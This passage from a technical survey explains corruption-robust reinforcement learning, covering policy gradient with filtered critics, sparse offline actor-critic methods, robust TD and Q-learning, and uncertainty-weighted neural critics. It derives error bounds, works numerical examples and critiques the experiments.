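- Moving from the recorded pairs to ν costs 1/(1 − γ), because a run stops at its first pair with probability 1 − γ.
- Adding up the losses over a whole run costs another 1/(1 − γ) outside the square root, or 1/(1 − γ)² inside it.

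The factor of 4 arises because the critic can be wrong about both the best policy's action and the current policy's action.

If γ = 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value exceeds 10. With two actions, κ = 1 and W = 10, the first term takes about 13,900 rounds to fall to 1. The second term is 89 times the critic's root-mean-square error, so an error of 0.1 in every round allows a loss of 8.9. A single bad round has little effect, because in a run of 13,900 rounds even a completely wrong critic can change the log-odds between two actions by at most 2ηW = 0.02 per round, which changes the odds by about 2 per cent.

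### Why least squares tolerates bounded corruption

Suppose an adversary corrupts a fraction ε of the M episodes in a round but must keep its false rewards between 0 and 1. The learner's random stopping limits the length of each run, so with probability at least 1 − δ, no false target exceeds the effective horizon H = log(M/δ)/log(1/γ). For γ = 0.9, M = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, H is about 116, although the average run lasts ten steps.

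The error bound follows from the gradient of the squared loss. Each record contributes 2φ(φᵀw − y), whose length is at most 2(W + H), so replacing a fraction ε of the records shifts the average gradient by at most 4(W + H)ε. At the fitted weights, the corrupted loss does not slope downwards in any permitted direction, so with unlimited data the true loss slopes downwards by at most 4(W + H)ε. The true weights are at most 2W away. The loss is quadratic with its minimum at the true weights, so the excess loss is half the slope towards them times the distance, and the mean squared prediction error is at most 4W(W + H)ε.

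Substituting this into the regret lemma gives a policy error of order √ε. Zhang and colleagues state the result as W√(Aκε/(1 − γ)³), up to logarithmic factors, plus an accuracy α that the learner chooses and can make small by collecting more data. The settings for η, T and M do not depend on ε, so the learner does not need to know ε. The proof treats the clean targets as bounded by H, although the paper's general assumptions allow unbounded clean rewards.

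The adversary can divide its bad episodes unevenly between rounds, but this does not make the bound worse. If it corrupts 1 per cent of the episodes in every round, the average of √ε over the rounds is √0.01 = 0.1, whereas if it corrupts every episode in 1 per cent of the rounds, the average is only 0.01.

The bound is too loose to predict actual losses. In the example with γ = 0.9 and constants set to one, it is about 45 at ε = 0.01, although no policy can lose more than 10. It falls below 10 only when ε is less than 0.0005, or one episode in 2,000. For α = 1, the published formula requires more than 10²⁰ episodes. W generally grows with the square root of the number of state-action pairs. For tabular problems, Zhang and colleagues remove this dependence by replacing W with 1/(1 − γ).

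### Filtered Policy Gradient

If false rewards are unbounded, a single corrupted episode can shift the average gradient by any amount. Zhang and colleagues introduced Filtered Policy Gradient (FPG) for this case. It keeps the same policy update but fits the critic with SEVER instead of least squares, removing records whose gradients are outliers. The policy error is of order ε^(1/4), where ε is the fraction of corrupted episodes, compared with √ε when false rewards are bounded. FPG still does not require knowing ε.

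The extra square root arises because SEVER stops filtering when the variance of the gradients is no longer suspicious, which can leave some false records undetected. If a fraction ε of the records is false, their gradients can each be about 1/√ε standard deviations from the average and together only roughly double the variance. If they all err in the same direction, they shift the average gradient by about ε × 1/√ε = √ε standard deviations. With ε = 0.01, each false gradient can be about ten standard deviations away, and the average moves by about 0.1 standard deviations.

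The table follows the error through each step, with values for ε = 0.01 in brackets and all other factors left out.

| Quantity | Least squares, bounded false rewards | SEVER, unbounded false rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the average gradient | ε (0.01) | √ε (0.1) |
| Mean squared prediction error | ε (0.01) | √ε (0.1) |
| Policy error | √ε (0.1) | ε^(1/4) (0.32) |
| Policy error if ν has uniform coverage | ε (0.01) | √ε (0.1) |

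The last row is not in the paper but follows from the same argument. Uniform coverage gives the loss a minimum curvature in every direction, so a small slope means the estimated weights are close to the true ones. The mean squared error is then of order slope²/ξ instead of slope times W. For bounded false rewards, this matches the lower bound's dependence on ε, but the error bound again depends on the dimension d because ξ is at most 1/d.

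SEVER's original guarantee holds with probability 9/10, but the regret lemma requires a bound on the expected error in every round. Zhang and colleagues therefore prove a version in which the failure probability p can be any value down to √ε, with an error that grows as 1/√p. Averaging over p gives an expected squared error of order √ε.

SEVER also fails if the corrupted fraction in a round exceeds some constant c. An adversary with an overall budget of ε can exceed c in at most a fraction ε/c of the rounds, which would be 16 per cent if c were 1/16 and ε were 0.01. The limit W on the weights bounds the damage in those rounds.

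Low-noise environments do not help FPG much, because random stopping makes the targets noisy. In a deterministic environment where every reward is 1 and γ = 0.9, the targets have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 9.5. FPG's advantage over least squares is therefore protection against huge rewards rather than greater precision. With reward noise of scale 1 and constants set to one, FPG's bound in the running example falls below 10 only when fewer than about one episode in 16 million is corrupted.

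### What fresh data and a good starting distribution provide

The proof that no learner can adapt to an unknown ε on a fixed dataset with partial coverage relies on an action that is rare in the data. In their offline work, Zhang and colleagues say the online learner has an advantage because it can test its current policy on new data.

In the natural policy gradient, the reset distribution ν prevents important state-action pairs from becoming rare. In each round, at least a fraction 1 − γ of the clean records come directly from ν, regardless of the current policy. If ν draws a pair half of the time and γ = 0.9, that pair makes up at least 5 per cent of the clean records on average. An adversary who can corrupt a fraction ε = 0.01 of the records can then corrupt at most about a fifth of that pair's records.

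A good reset distribution also lets the method avoid the dHε lower bound for fixed datasets. That bound applies to data gathered without knowledge of the environment, but a distribution ν with a small κ already contains information about where the best policy goes. Without this information, the error can depend on the dimension again through κ. If ν is uniform over 1,000 states in a tabular problem and the best policy spends all its time in one of them, κ is 1,000. At ε = 0.01, √(κε) is then about 3.2, compared with 0.1 when κ = 1.

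*Linear Convergence for Natural Policy Gradient with Log-linear Policy Parametrization* (2022) proves faster convergence for softmax policies without corruption. It makes a similar assumption and notes that a suitable choice of distribution can satisfy it. This is easiest in a simulator that can start from any state, since a physical robot usually cannot start an episode in the middle of a fall, for example.

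### Exploring without a good starting distribution

Zhang and colleagues also analyse a method that builds its own starting distribution. It adapts an earlier exploration method, Policy Cover-Policy Gradient, and keeps all the policies learned so far in a "policy cover". In each round, runs start from state-action pairs that these policies visit. The learner receives a bonus of 1/(1 − γ) for reaching pairs whose features are rare in the cover. This encourages exploration, unlike a pessimism bonus, which discourages it. The method then trains a new policy with the natural policy gradient and adds it to the cover.

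The resulting policy error is of order d²ε^(1/7), and the learner must know ε to choose the algorithm's settings. The algorithm calls SEVER, but the proof uses the least-squares bound that assumes false rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the proof does not cover unbounded corruption.

The power 1/7 comes from the number of rounds. To reach accuracy α on clean data, the method needs N rounds, where N is of order d/α³. The estimate of the feature covariance can fail in any round whose corrupted fraction exceeds order 1/N, and the adversary can corrupt up to order N²ε rounds this heavily. The proof adds the full loss from these rounds to the error, which gives a term of order d²ε/α⁶. Setting α = ε^(1/7) balances this term with α. The proof appears loose here because the final policy is an average over all N rounds. Dividing the loss by N would give dε/α³ and a rate of about ε^(1/4).

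As published, the bound is useful only for extremely small ε. Its d²ε^(1/7) term exceeds 1 once d is above ε^(−1/14), which is about 1.4 for ε = 0.01. With ten features and the same ε, the term is about 52 before constants. Zhang and colleagues instead say the bound becomes vacuous when d reaches order ε^(−2/3), or about 22 for this ε. They expect that avoiding the dependence on dimension would require the learner to move gradually towards the states that the best policy visits.

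### The MuJoCo experiments of 2021

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested a neural-network version of FPG on six control tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They built it on trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a variant of the natural policy gradient that limits how far the policy can change in one update. The adversary corrupted 1 per cent of the episodes by reversing the sign of every reward and multiplying it by a factor between 1 and 64. Zhang and colleagues tried seven such factors and chose the most harmful one for each learning algorithm. They repeated every run with three random seeds.

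In all six tasks, ordinary TRPO learned well on clean data but failed completely under attack, and a factor of 64 was the most harmful. With or without the attack, FPG performed about as well as TRPO did on clean data. On the Humanoid task, TRPO also learned well when the factor was 1, 2 or 4, which is consistent with the theory for bounded corruption. The filter caught a larger share of the false data as the factor grew. In a separate demonstration with a factor of 100, a simulated cheetah learned to run backwards when trained with TRPO and forwards when trained with FPG.

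The attack's effect on the average target helps to explain these results. Reversing the sign of 1 per cent of the targets and multiplying them by k changes an average target of y to (0.99 − 0.01k)y, which is 0.35y for k = 64 and slightly negative for k = 100. The effect on a single update can be worse. Each update used 25,000 time steps, or 25 episodes if every episode lasts 1,000 steps. With k = 64, one false episode among 25 would change the average to (0.96 − 0.04 × 64)y = −1.6y, and the update would push the policy in the wrong direction.

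The tested algorithm differs from the one in the theorem. It removes a fixed share of the data, by default ε/2 in each of four passes, so it requires an upper bound on ε. It filters individual time steps instead of whole episodes. It also trains a separate value network on the remaining data, using a fitting method that is not itself robust.

The attack was simple and not designed to evade the filter. A harder test would use false rewards just small enough to survive filtering, the case that determines the ε^(1/4) bound. The experiment also had no baseline that clips rewards. Clipping would have reduced a factor of 64 to close to 1, at which plain TRPO still worked on Humanoid. The results therefore show that filtering stops crude attacks with large rewards, but not that a filter is needed to stop them. Computing the singular vector also takes a lot of computation for large networks, and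 Zhang and colleagues left open whether the approach would work with other policy-gradient algorithms.

### Why pointwise bonuses break down with many features

On a fixed dataset with partial coverage, value iteration subtracts a pessimism bonus at every state-action pair. Tran and colleagues show that this approach runs into difficulty when the number of features d exceeds the number of records and only k of the features matter.

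A sparse robust regression returns weights that differ from the correct ones only in a set S of at most 2k coordinates. The critic's error at a state-action pair is therefore at most α‖φ_S‖, where α measures the regression error on the data, φ_S keeps only the coordinates of φ in S, and ‖·‖ is the inverse-covariance norm from the pessimism bonus. The average of this bound over the comparison policy's pairs is of order α√(kκ), which does not depend on d.

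But the learner does not know S, so to be safe at every pair, the bonus must use the largest value of ‖φ_S‖ over all sets of 2k coordinates. The worst set can differ from pair to pair.

For example, suppose that ten of 1,000 features are non-zero at each pair, with random positions and random values of 1 or −1, so every feature has a variance of 0.01. Let k = 5, and let the comparison policy visit the same mix of pairs as the data, so κ = 1. For a fixed set of ten coordinates, ‖φ_S‖² averages 10 × 0.01/0.01 = 10. But the worst set at each pair is that pair's own ten non-zero features, for which ‖φ_S‖² = 10/0.01 = 1,000. The safe bonus is therefore at least ten times the average bonus for a known set. It equals the bonus that uses all 1,000 features, so knowing that only five features matter does not reduce it.

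Tran and colleagues give a different example, where each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the data have covariance λI. They prove that taking the worst set adds about k/λ to the squared norm. A fixed set already has an average squared norm of k/λ, so this only about doubles it. The example with rare features shows the dependence on d more clearly.

Value iteration cannot easily avoid the pointwise bonus because it chooses its policy after fitting the critic, and the maximum could pick any state-action pair whose value is overestimated. Without further assumptions, the algorithm has to ensure that no pair is overestimated.

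### Pessimism only at the initial state

An actor-critic method fixes a policy π before evaluating it, so the critic only has to avoid overestimating the value of π at the initial state s₁, even if it overestimates some other state-action pairs. In May 2026, Tran and colleagues published a method based on this idea. It has the first non-vacuous guarantee for sparse problems with more features than records and data that cover only one good policy. "Non-vacuous" here means that the bound shrinks to zero on clean data as the dataset grows.

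Let R_h(w_{h+1}) be the weights that a sparse robust regression returns at step h when its targets are the reward plus the next state's value under π and w_{h+1}. For each policy, the critic chooses w₁, …, w_H to solve

minimise Σ_a π₁(a | s₁) φ(s₁, a)ᵀw₁

subject, at every step h, to

- ‖w_h − R_h(w_{h+1})‖²_Σ̂ ≤ α_h²
- ‖w_h‖₁ ≤ H + 1 − h
- at most k non-zero coordinates in w_h

Here ‖v‖²_Σ̂ = vᵀΣ̂_h v, where Σ̂_h is the empirical feature covariance with λ + ε added to every eigenvalue. The objective is the estimated value of π at the initial state. The first constraint keeps each set of weights close to the regression result, and the other two limit the size of the weights and the number of features they use.

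If α_h is large enough to cover the regression error, the true weights of π satisfy all the constraints. The minimum therefore cannot exceed the true value of π, so the estimate is pessimistic, as required. Setting α_h requires a bound on ε, as the impossibility result for partial coverage suggests.

The actor then adds η times the critic's weights to its own parameters, as in the natural policy gradient, and the critic evaluates the new policy on the same data. The final policy is again a mixture over the rounds.

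The proof treats each critic as exact in a slightly different environment. Adding the critic's Bellman error at each pair to that pair's reward creates an MDP in which the critic's values for π are correct. Three comparisons then bound the suboptimality gap:

1. Pessimism ensures that π is worth no more in the altered MDP than in the real one.
2. The mirror-descent argument bounds how far the actor's policies fall short of the comparison policy in the altered MDPs, on average over the rounds.
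3. The comparison policy's value differs between the two MDPs by at most the average change in reward along its path, which is of order α_h√(kκ) at each step.

The third comparison uses one set S for all pairs at a given step, so the maximum over sets never appears. The learner does not need to know S, because S occurs only in the proof.

### The bounds and the remaining computational obstacle

Tran and colleagues obtain a corruption term of order H³√(κkε) with the exact sparse estimator, which must search over subsets of features. The term is of order H³√(κk)·ε^(1/4) with the efficient estimator because, as in FPG, the regression's squared error rises from order ε to order √ε, and its square root is of order ε^(1/4). On clean data, the error of both versions shrinks only as N^(−1/4). With the exact estimator, the corruption term dominates once N exceeds order k/ε², which is 50,000 trajectories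 for k = 5 and ε = 0.01, ignoring logarithmic factors.

For H = 5, k = 5, κ = 1.5 and ε = 0.001, with constants set to one, the corruption term is about 11 for the exact estimator and 61 for the efficient one, while the largest possible policy value is 5. The terms drop below 5 when the adversary corrupts fewer than about one trajectory in 4,700 for the exact estimator, or one in 22 million for the efficient one. Replacing k with d = 1,000 would increase both terms by a factor of 14. The bounds therefore avoid the dependence on d but do not guarantee a good policy at realistic levels of corruption. They are loose partly because the analysis, like that of R-LSVI, allows all the corrupted trajectories to fall into one of the H random subsets.

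The proof may also need an extra step, because it applies the regression guarantee to each of the actor's policies as if they were fixed in advance, but every policy after the first depends on the data. The usual remedy is to prove the guarantee for all possible policies and value functions at once, which could add factors to the bound.

Even with the efficient estimator, the whole method is not efficient, because limiting the number of non-zero coordinates makes the critic's problem hard. Tran and colleagues know of no polynomial-time method for solving it without further assumptions on the data. Dropping the limit would restore a factor of √(κd) in the bound, and the problem might still not be convex, because R_h(w_{h+1}) is generally not linear in w_{h+1} when the regression is robust.

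Under uniform coverage, the critic needs no pessimism, and both the sparse actor-critic and sparse value iteration run in polynomial time. Their corruption term is of order H³k√ε/ξ. For partial coverage, Tran and colleagues suggest looking for either a convex substitute for the sparsity limit or conditions on the data that make the problem tractable. The paper includes no experiments.

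## Value learning from a stream of corrupted data

The methods described so far gather a batch of records and then fit a critic to it. Temporal-difference (TD) learning and Q-learning instead adjust the critic slightly after every transition. This suits an agent that learns while it acts, but with only one record at a time, the learner can't compare a suspicious reward with others.

### Small steps towards the same fit

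TD learning evaluates a fixed policy. Let φ(s) describe a state alone and let the critic be V̂(s) = φ(s)ᵀw. After each transition, the weights change as follows:

w ← w + α (r + γφ(s′)ᵀw − φ(s)ᵀw) φ(s)

The bracket is the regression target minus the fitted value, and α is the step size. The updates average to zero when

(Σ − γΣ′)w = b, with Σ = E[φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ], Σ′ = E[φ(s)φ(s′)ᵀ] and b = E[φ(s)r]

Repeated least-squares fits aim at the same solution as TD. *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Greenwald and Parr, 2025) shows that both are the same iterative method for solving this linear system. TD's update is the remaining error in the equation multiplied by the constant α, while a complete refit multiplies that error by Σ⁻¹. Taking several small steps before refreshing the targets lies between the two.

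TD can converge on data where repeated refitting diverges. Suppose every record has feature 0.5 and leads to a state with feature −1, and γ = 0.9. Each complete refit multiplies the error in w by −1.8, so the fits diverge, but each TD step with α = 0.1 multiplies it by 0.93, so TD converges. If the next state's feature is 1, as in the earlier example of growing errors, both diverge.

Q-learning is a method for finding the best policy. In its tabular form, it replaces Q(s, a) with (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′)), where the maximum is over the next action a′. This version is asynchronous, so each step updates only the state-action pair just visited.

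### The effect of one false reward

Suppose a state always leads back to itself with a reward of 1, and γ = 0.9, so its value is 10. With α = 0.01, one false reward of a million raises the estimate by 10,000. Each clean update then removes a thousandth of the remaining error, so the error takes about 9,200 updates to fall below 1. If ε = 0.001, the next false reward arrives after about 1,000 steps on average.

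Shrinking α over time averages out noise but does not remove the bias. *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) proves that TD then converges to (1 − ε)w* + εw_C, where w* is the correct solution and w_C is the solution that would be correct if the false rewards were the true ones. By choosing the false rewards, an adversary can make TD converge to any weights. In the example, a false reward of −1,999 once in a thousand steps changes the estimated value from 10 to −10.

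If clean rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner clips every reward to that range, the values under w_C also lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). By the same formula, the final error in the tabular case is then at most ε/(1 − γ), or 0.01 in the example. The learner doesn't need to store past data. The more complex methods below are for rewards without a useful known range.

### Robust-TD

In the setting of Maity and Mitra's algorithm, Robust-TD, an adversary can replace each reward, with probability ε, by any number but cannot alter the states. Clean rewards may have heavy tails as long as their means are at most r̄ in absolute value and their standard deviations are at most ρ. The features must be linearly independent and have norm at most 1. The data form a single trajectory of an irreducible, aperiodic Markov chain, with the first state drawn from the chain's stationary distribution.

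Rewards enter the TD update only through the product φ(s)r, whose long-run average is b. After an initial waiting period, the algorithm takes these steps at every transition:

1. For each feature i, list the products φᵢ(s)r from all past steps.
2. Keep every m-th product.
3. Split these products into groups, average each group and let b̂ᵢ be the median of the averages.
4. If the vector b̂ is longer than a preset threshold, replace it with zero.
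5. Update the weights as in ordinary TD, with b̂ in place of φ(s)r.

A robust average of the raw rewards would not show how rewards depend on the features. Keeping a separate average for each state would preserve this information, but it would require memory for every state, which a linear critic is meant to avoid.

The number of groups is at least 12 times the expected number of false products, so most groups are clean and the median stays within the range of the clean groups' averages. The groups are therefore small. With ε = 0.01, each contains about eight products, and their average has about a third of the noise of a single product. When group size is proportional to 1/ε, the noise in the averages is of order √ε, which determines the size of the corruption error. The threshold in step 4 limits the damage in the rare cases where the median fails.

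After T steps, the expected squared error of the weights is at most of order

τ_mix σ²d/(ξ²(1 − γ)²T) + εσ₁²d/(ξ²(1 − γ)²)

with logarithmic factors omitted from the first term. Here τ_mix is the mixing time, explained below, and ξ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. The scale σ₁ is the largest of 1, r̄ and ρ, and σ is the largest of σ₁ and the lengths of the initial and correct weight vectors. On clean data, the rate matches that of ordinary TD. The root-mean-square corruption error is of order σ₁√(dε)/(ξ(1 − γ)), however large the false rewards are. Solving the linear system once with b̂ gives the same corruption term: the error in b̂ is of order σ₁√(dε), and solving the system divides it by ξ(1 − γ) at worst. Updating in small steps therefore neither adds to the corruption error nor reduces it.

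Maity and Mitra also prove a lower bound. For any estimator, there is a problem in which its error is at least of order ρ√ε/(1 − γ) with probability at least 1/2, even if the samples are independent. The proof again uses two problems that look identical after corruption. For example, let ε = 0.01 and ρ = 1. Rewards are always 0 in the first problem, and in the second they are 10 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. An adversary who inserts a 10 into 1 per cent of the first problem's records makes the two indistinguishable, although their mean rewards differ by 0.1 and, with γ = 0.9, their values differ by 1.

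The upper bound contains a factor of √d/ξ that the lower bound lacks, and Maity and Mitra have no lower bound that supports the dependence on ξ. The published settings also require ε to be below 1/48, about 2 per cent. With ten features, ε = 0.01, a mixing time of ten steps and a run of 100 million steps, the guarantee for the median takes effect only after about 49 million steps.

### What correlation between samples changes

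Most results in robust statistics assume that clean samples are independent. Suppose the warehouse robot alternates between long spells with a charged battery, when it earns 1 per step, and long spells with a low battery, when it earns 0.2. If it is charged 60 per cent of the time, its mean reward is 0.68. But groups of consecutive steps shorter than a spell mostly average either 1 or 0.2, so the median of the averages is 1 rather than 0.68, even though every record is clean. A filter designed for independent data could also flag a low-battery spell as a cluster of outliers.

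Maity and Mitra keep only every m-th sample, with m large enough that they can treat the remaining samples as independent. They set m to log₂(6N/δ) mixing times, where N is the number of steps and δ is the failure probability. The mixing time is the number of steps after which the distribution of the state, from any starting state, is within a total variation distance of 1/4 of the long-run distribution. Each further mixing time at least halves the bound on this distance. The effective sample size is about N/m.

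For example, suppose the battery switches between its two states with probability 0.01 at each step, which gives a mixing time of 35 steps. With N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, m is 707 and only 15 samples remain after thinning. Averaging the battery state over all 10,000 steps would be as precise as averaging about 100 independent samples, so the thinning discards useful information to make the proof work.

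Correlation increases the sampling error but not the corruption term, because each reward is corrupted independently. About a fraction ε of the kept samples is therefore corrupted for any m. This would not hold under strong contamination. With m = 100 and ε = 0.01, an adversary who knew which samples the learner keeps could corrupt all of them.

*Online Estimation and Inference for Robust Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Tu and colleagues, 2023) presents ROPE, a method that uses every sample and stores no history. ROPE replaces the squared TD error with a smooth version of the Huber loss. It keeps running averages of the gradient and of a d × d matrix that sets the direction and size of each update, so it needs no step size. Early outliers are hard to recognise because the learner has little data to compare them with and cannot use later observations.

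ROPE raises its threshold over time to remove the bias that the Huber loss causes on clean data, but a higher threshold also gives outliers more influence. If the threshold grows as n^(1/4) over n steps, m_n outliers contribute an error of order √d·m_n/n^(3/4). In a million steps, 100 outliers contribute about 0.003√d and 10,000 contribute about 0.32√d. If the share of false rewards stays at 1 per cent, this term keeps growing with n. ROPE therefore suits occasional faults but not a constant rate of corruption.

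### Q-learning with guarded reward averages

Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, extend the approach to learning the best policy. Their algorithm, Robust Async-Q, uses the same model of reward corruption and stores a list of past rewards for each state-action pair. At each step it does the following:

1. Add the new reward to the list for the visited pair.
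2. Compute a trimmed mean of that list.
3. If the mean's absolute value exceeds a threshold, replace it with zero.
4. Apply the ordinary Q-learning update with this number in place of the reward.

The threshold is zero during an initial waiting period. It then jumps to a high value and shrinks towards the largest plausible mean reward plus an allowance of order √ε. With 20 equally common pairs, a million steps and a 5 per cent failure probability, the waiting period lasts about 26,000 steps.

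Let p_min be the rarest pair's share of the steps, and let σ̃ be a bound on both the means and the standard deviations of the clean rewards. With high probability, the largest error in the Q-table after T steps is at most of order

σ̃/(p_min^(3/2)(1 − γ)^(5/2)√T) + σ̃√ε/(p_min(1 − γ))

with logarithmic factors omitted. The paper also proves a lower bound of order σ̄√ε/(1 − γ), where σ̄ bounds the standard deviations. This holds even if the learner observes every pair at every step.

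The learner must know p_min and an upper bound on ε. If it doesn't know σ̃, it can use a threshold that grows as a power of time and eventually exceeds the correct one. The corruption term then has the same order as before, but the sampling term depends somewhat more strongly on σ̃. If the data come from a single trajectory, the learner must also know the mixing time, and it keeps only every m-th transition, which multiplies the sampling term by √m.

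If clean rewards have no noise, the learner can take the median of each pair's rewards instead. Once there is enough data, more than half of those rewards are correct and identical, so the median is exact and the corruption term disappears. This is consistent with the lower bound, which is zero when σ̄ is zero.

### Batching and false next states

In July 2026, Maity and Mitra published BR-Async-Q, which also tolerates false next states. It uses their two-coin corruption model, with probability ε_R for a false reward and ε_Y for a false next state. The algorithm divides T steps into about 2 log T/(1 − γ) epochs. With γ = 0.9 and a billion steps, this gives 415 epochs of about 2.4 million steps each. In every epoch it takes these steps:

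1. Freeze the Q-table and use it to compute the value of each observed next state.
2. For each state-action pair, collect the epoch's rewards and next-state values in separate lists.
3. Take a trimmed mean of the rewards and clip it to a plausible range.
4. Average the next-state values after clipping them to the range that the Q-table can reach.
5. Add the reward estimate to γ times the next-state estimate, and move the Q-table towards the result with step size α.

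Substituting the number of epochs into the published step size gives α ≈ 1/2, so each update goes halfway to the new estimate. The sampling term is of order σ̃/((1 − γ)^(5/2)√(p_min T)), and the corruption term is the larger of

σ̃ε_Y/(1 − γ)² and σ̄√ε_R/(1 − γ)

The second expression matches the lower bound for false rewards. The first has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) because a false next state can shift a target by the full range of the values. Maity and Mitra give no lower bound for false next states.

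Unlike the bound for Robust Async-Q, this corruption term does not contain p_min. The adversary can act only at random times, so about a fraction ε of each pair's data is corrupted, however rare the pair. Maity and Mitra attribute the factor of 1/p_min in the earlier bound to the high variance of updates from single samples. The factor may partly be an artefact of the proof, since a pair that is visited less often receives fewer reward errors as well as fewer updates. Under strong contamination, the dependence on p_min would return, because the adversary could direct all its changes at the rarest pair.

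BR-Async-Q requires ε_R, p_min and bounds on the rewards. The theorem assumes that the current state at each step is an independent draw from the long-run distribution, though Maity and Mitra say the analysis extends to single trajectories. On a single trajectory, each record's next state is also the following record's current state. The adversary cannot alter current states, so the learner could detect a false next state by comparing the two records.

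In simulations on a grid world with 100 states and 40 actions, the attack replaced rewards with −10⁶ or −10⁸ and next states with random ones. Ordinary Q-learning had large errors, while BR-Async-Q settled near the correct values. The conditions were far from those the theorem assumes. The longest epoch in a comparison of epoch lengths had 10,000 steps, an average of 2.5 visits per state-action pair, whereas the theorem would require more than two million steps. Some tests used ε = 0.2, for which the published trimming formula gives no valid cutoffs. The simulations also did not include a baseline that clipped rewards to their known range.

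### One numerical case

Suppose there are ten states and two actions, and every state-action pair is equally common. Clean rewards are always 1 or −1 and γ = 0.9, so all values lie between −10 and 10. Let ε = 0.01 for every kind of corruption. The table gives each method's corruption error with unlimited data and all constants set to one. For Robust-TD, the error is the length of the error vector over the ten states. For the other methods, it is the largest error at any state or state-action pair.

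| Method | Adversary may replace | Error | What the learner must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TD or Q-learning | Rewards | Unlimited | Nothing about the corruption |
| The same with clipped rewards | Rewards | 0.2 | Range of the rewards |
| Robust-TD | Rewards | 32 | ε, ξ, mixing time, bounds on reward means and variances |
| Robust Async-Q | Rewards | 20 | ε, p_min; mixing time for a single trajectory |
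| BR-Async-Q | Rewards and next states | 1 | ε_R, p_min, bounds on reward means and variances |
| Lower bound for any method | Rewards | 1 | – |

The bounds for Robust-TD and Robust Async-Q are uninformative here, since estimating zero everywhere would give an error no larger than the bounds allow. Clipping does better than the lower bound because the lower bound also covers clean rewards with no known range. The sampling terms differ even more. With a 5 per cent failure probability, the sampling term falls to 1 after about a billion steps for BR-Async-Q and about 3 × 10¹³ steps for Robust Async-Q.

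### When to store the data and refit

BR-Async-Q is close to robust value iteration with a tabular critic, where the regression is a robust mean for each state-action pair. Both use fresh records for each fit. Robust value iteration also handles linear critics and false current states and actions.

Saving memory is a weak reason to choose these streaming methods, because all except ROPE store past data. Robust-TD keeps d products per step, Robust Async-Q keeps every reward, and BR-Async-Q keeps all samples from the current epoch. If storage is available, it is usually better to save the transitions and refit periodically. Later records then help identify early outliers, and an engineer can audit the data or try another value of ε. Updating from the stream makes more sense when clipping to a known range is enough, or when the environment changes so quickly that old records are misleading.

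Stored data also allow experience replay, in which the learner updates on randomly chosen past transitions. According to *Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data* (2020), replay provably helps small-step least squares on specially structured Markov chains, but not in general.

### Dependent data with false states

The Q-learning methods assume that the current state is always correct. But if a log stores each state only once, a false entry corrupts both the transition into that state and the transition out of it, and the learner has no second copy to check it against.

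Research on identifying dynamical systems distinguishes this case from an easier one, in which an attacker disturbs the system but the log stays accurate. The features are then genuine and only the targets are unusual, so a Huber loss can work. *Huber-based Robust System Identification with Near-Optimal Guarantees Across Independent and Adversarial Regimes* (2026) shows that the error is at most on the order of the loss threshold when attacks are sparse. *System Identification under Noise and Attack Regimes* (2026) shows that, under independent, mean-zero noise, the Huber estimator reaches the optimal 1/√T rate if the noise is symmetric or the system is linear.

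Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi (October 2026) study false states in the log of a linear system. Before fitting, their penalised estimator drops any transition in which a coordinate of either state exceeds a fixed limit. They use this simple filter because the proofs behind iterative filters require independent data, and the records in the log are dependent. Their error bound is of order √ε, which is worse than the best rate for independent data, of order ε. They suggest how the better rate might be proved but leave this to future work.

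Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi also tested their estimators on simulated systems with 50 state variables, trajectories of up to 800 steps and up to 10 per cent false states. Longer trajectories reduced the error of every method except least squares and one of the trimmed estimators. At 10 per cent corruption, the method that weighted states and transitions separately performed best. If the learner can restart the system, it can collect independent trajectories, and methods from earlier work they cite then tolerate strong contamination of a fraction of whole trajectories.

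## Protecting neural-network critics and testing them

Most large applications use a neural network as the critic. A network learns its features during training, so the user has no fixed feature map to whiten or filter beforehand. The closest theory comes from Ye and colleagues, who replace the linear critic with a general class of functions. They assume that the class contains the exact Bellman backup of every value function between 0 and 1, and they scale rewards so that no episode's total reward exceeds 1.

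### Weighting records by uncertainty

Suppose first that the problem has one step. Each target is yᵢ = f*(zᵢ) + ζᵢ + noise, where zᵢ is a state-action pair, f* is the true Q-function and ζᵢ is the corruption of that record. The total corruption ζ is the sum of |ζᵢ|. The least-squares fit f̂ matches the corrupted targets at least as well as f* does. Rearranging this inequality gives

Σᵢ (f̂(zᵢ) − f*(zᵢ))² ≤ noise term + 2 Σᵢ (f̂(zᵢ) − f*(zᵢ)) ζᵢ

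The noise term is of order G, the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class closely. Predictions lie between 0 and 1, so the last term is at most 2ζ. The square root of the total squared error is therefore of order √(G + ζ).

To reduce the effect of ζ, Ye and colleagues minimise Σᵢ (f(zᵢ) − yᵢ)²/σᵢ² instead, with

σᵢ² = max(1, uᵢ/α)

uᵢ = sup over f, f′ of |f(zᵢ) − f′(zᵢ)| / √(λ + Σⱼ (f(zⱼ) − f′(zⱼ))²/σⱼ²)

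The uncertainty uᵢ is large if two functions in the class can nearly agree on the rest of the data and still disagree at zᵢ. For a linear critic, uᵢ is at most the inverse-covariance norm of φ(zᵢ), where the covariance matrix Λ is a weighted sum over the records. The constant α sets how much uncertainty a record may have before it loses weight.

Each uncertainty depends on all the weights, so the algorithm computes them in rounds:

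1. Set every σᵢ to 1.
2. Compute every uᵢ using the current weights.
3. Set σᵢ² to max(1, uᵢ/α).
4. Return to step 2 until no σᵢ² has more than doubled in the last round.

Giving some records less weight reduces the information in the sum, which raises the uncertainties, so the σᵢ can only grow from round to round, and they converge. The stopping rule leaves each σᵢ² within a factor of two of its target, which is close enough for the proof.

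By the definition of uᵢ, the error at zᵢ is at most uᵢ√(λ + L), where L is the weighted sum of squared errors. Dividing by σᵢ² cancels uᵢ and leaves a factor of order α, so the corruption term is at most of order αζ√(λ + L). Solving for L gives an error √L of order αζ + √G. Choosing α = √G/ζ makes this error of order √G for any ζ.

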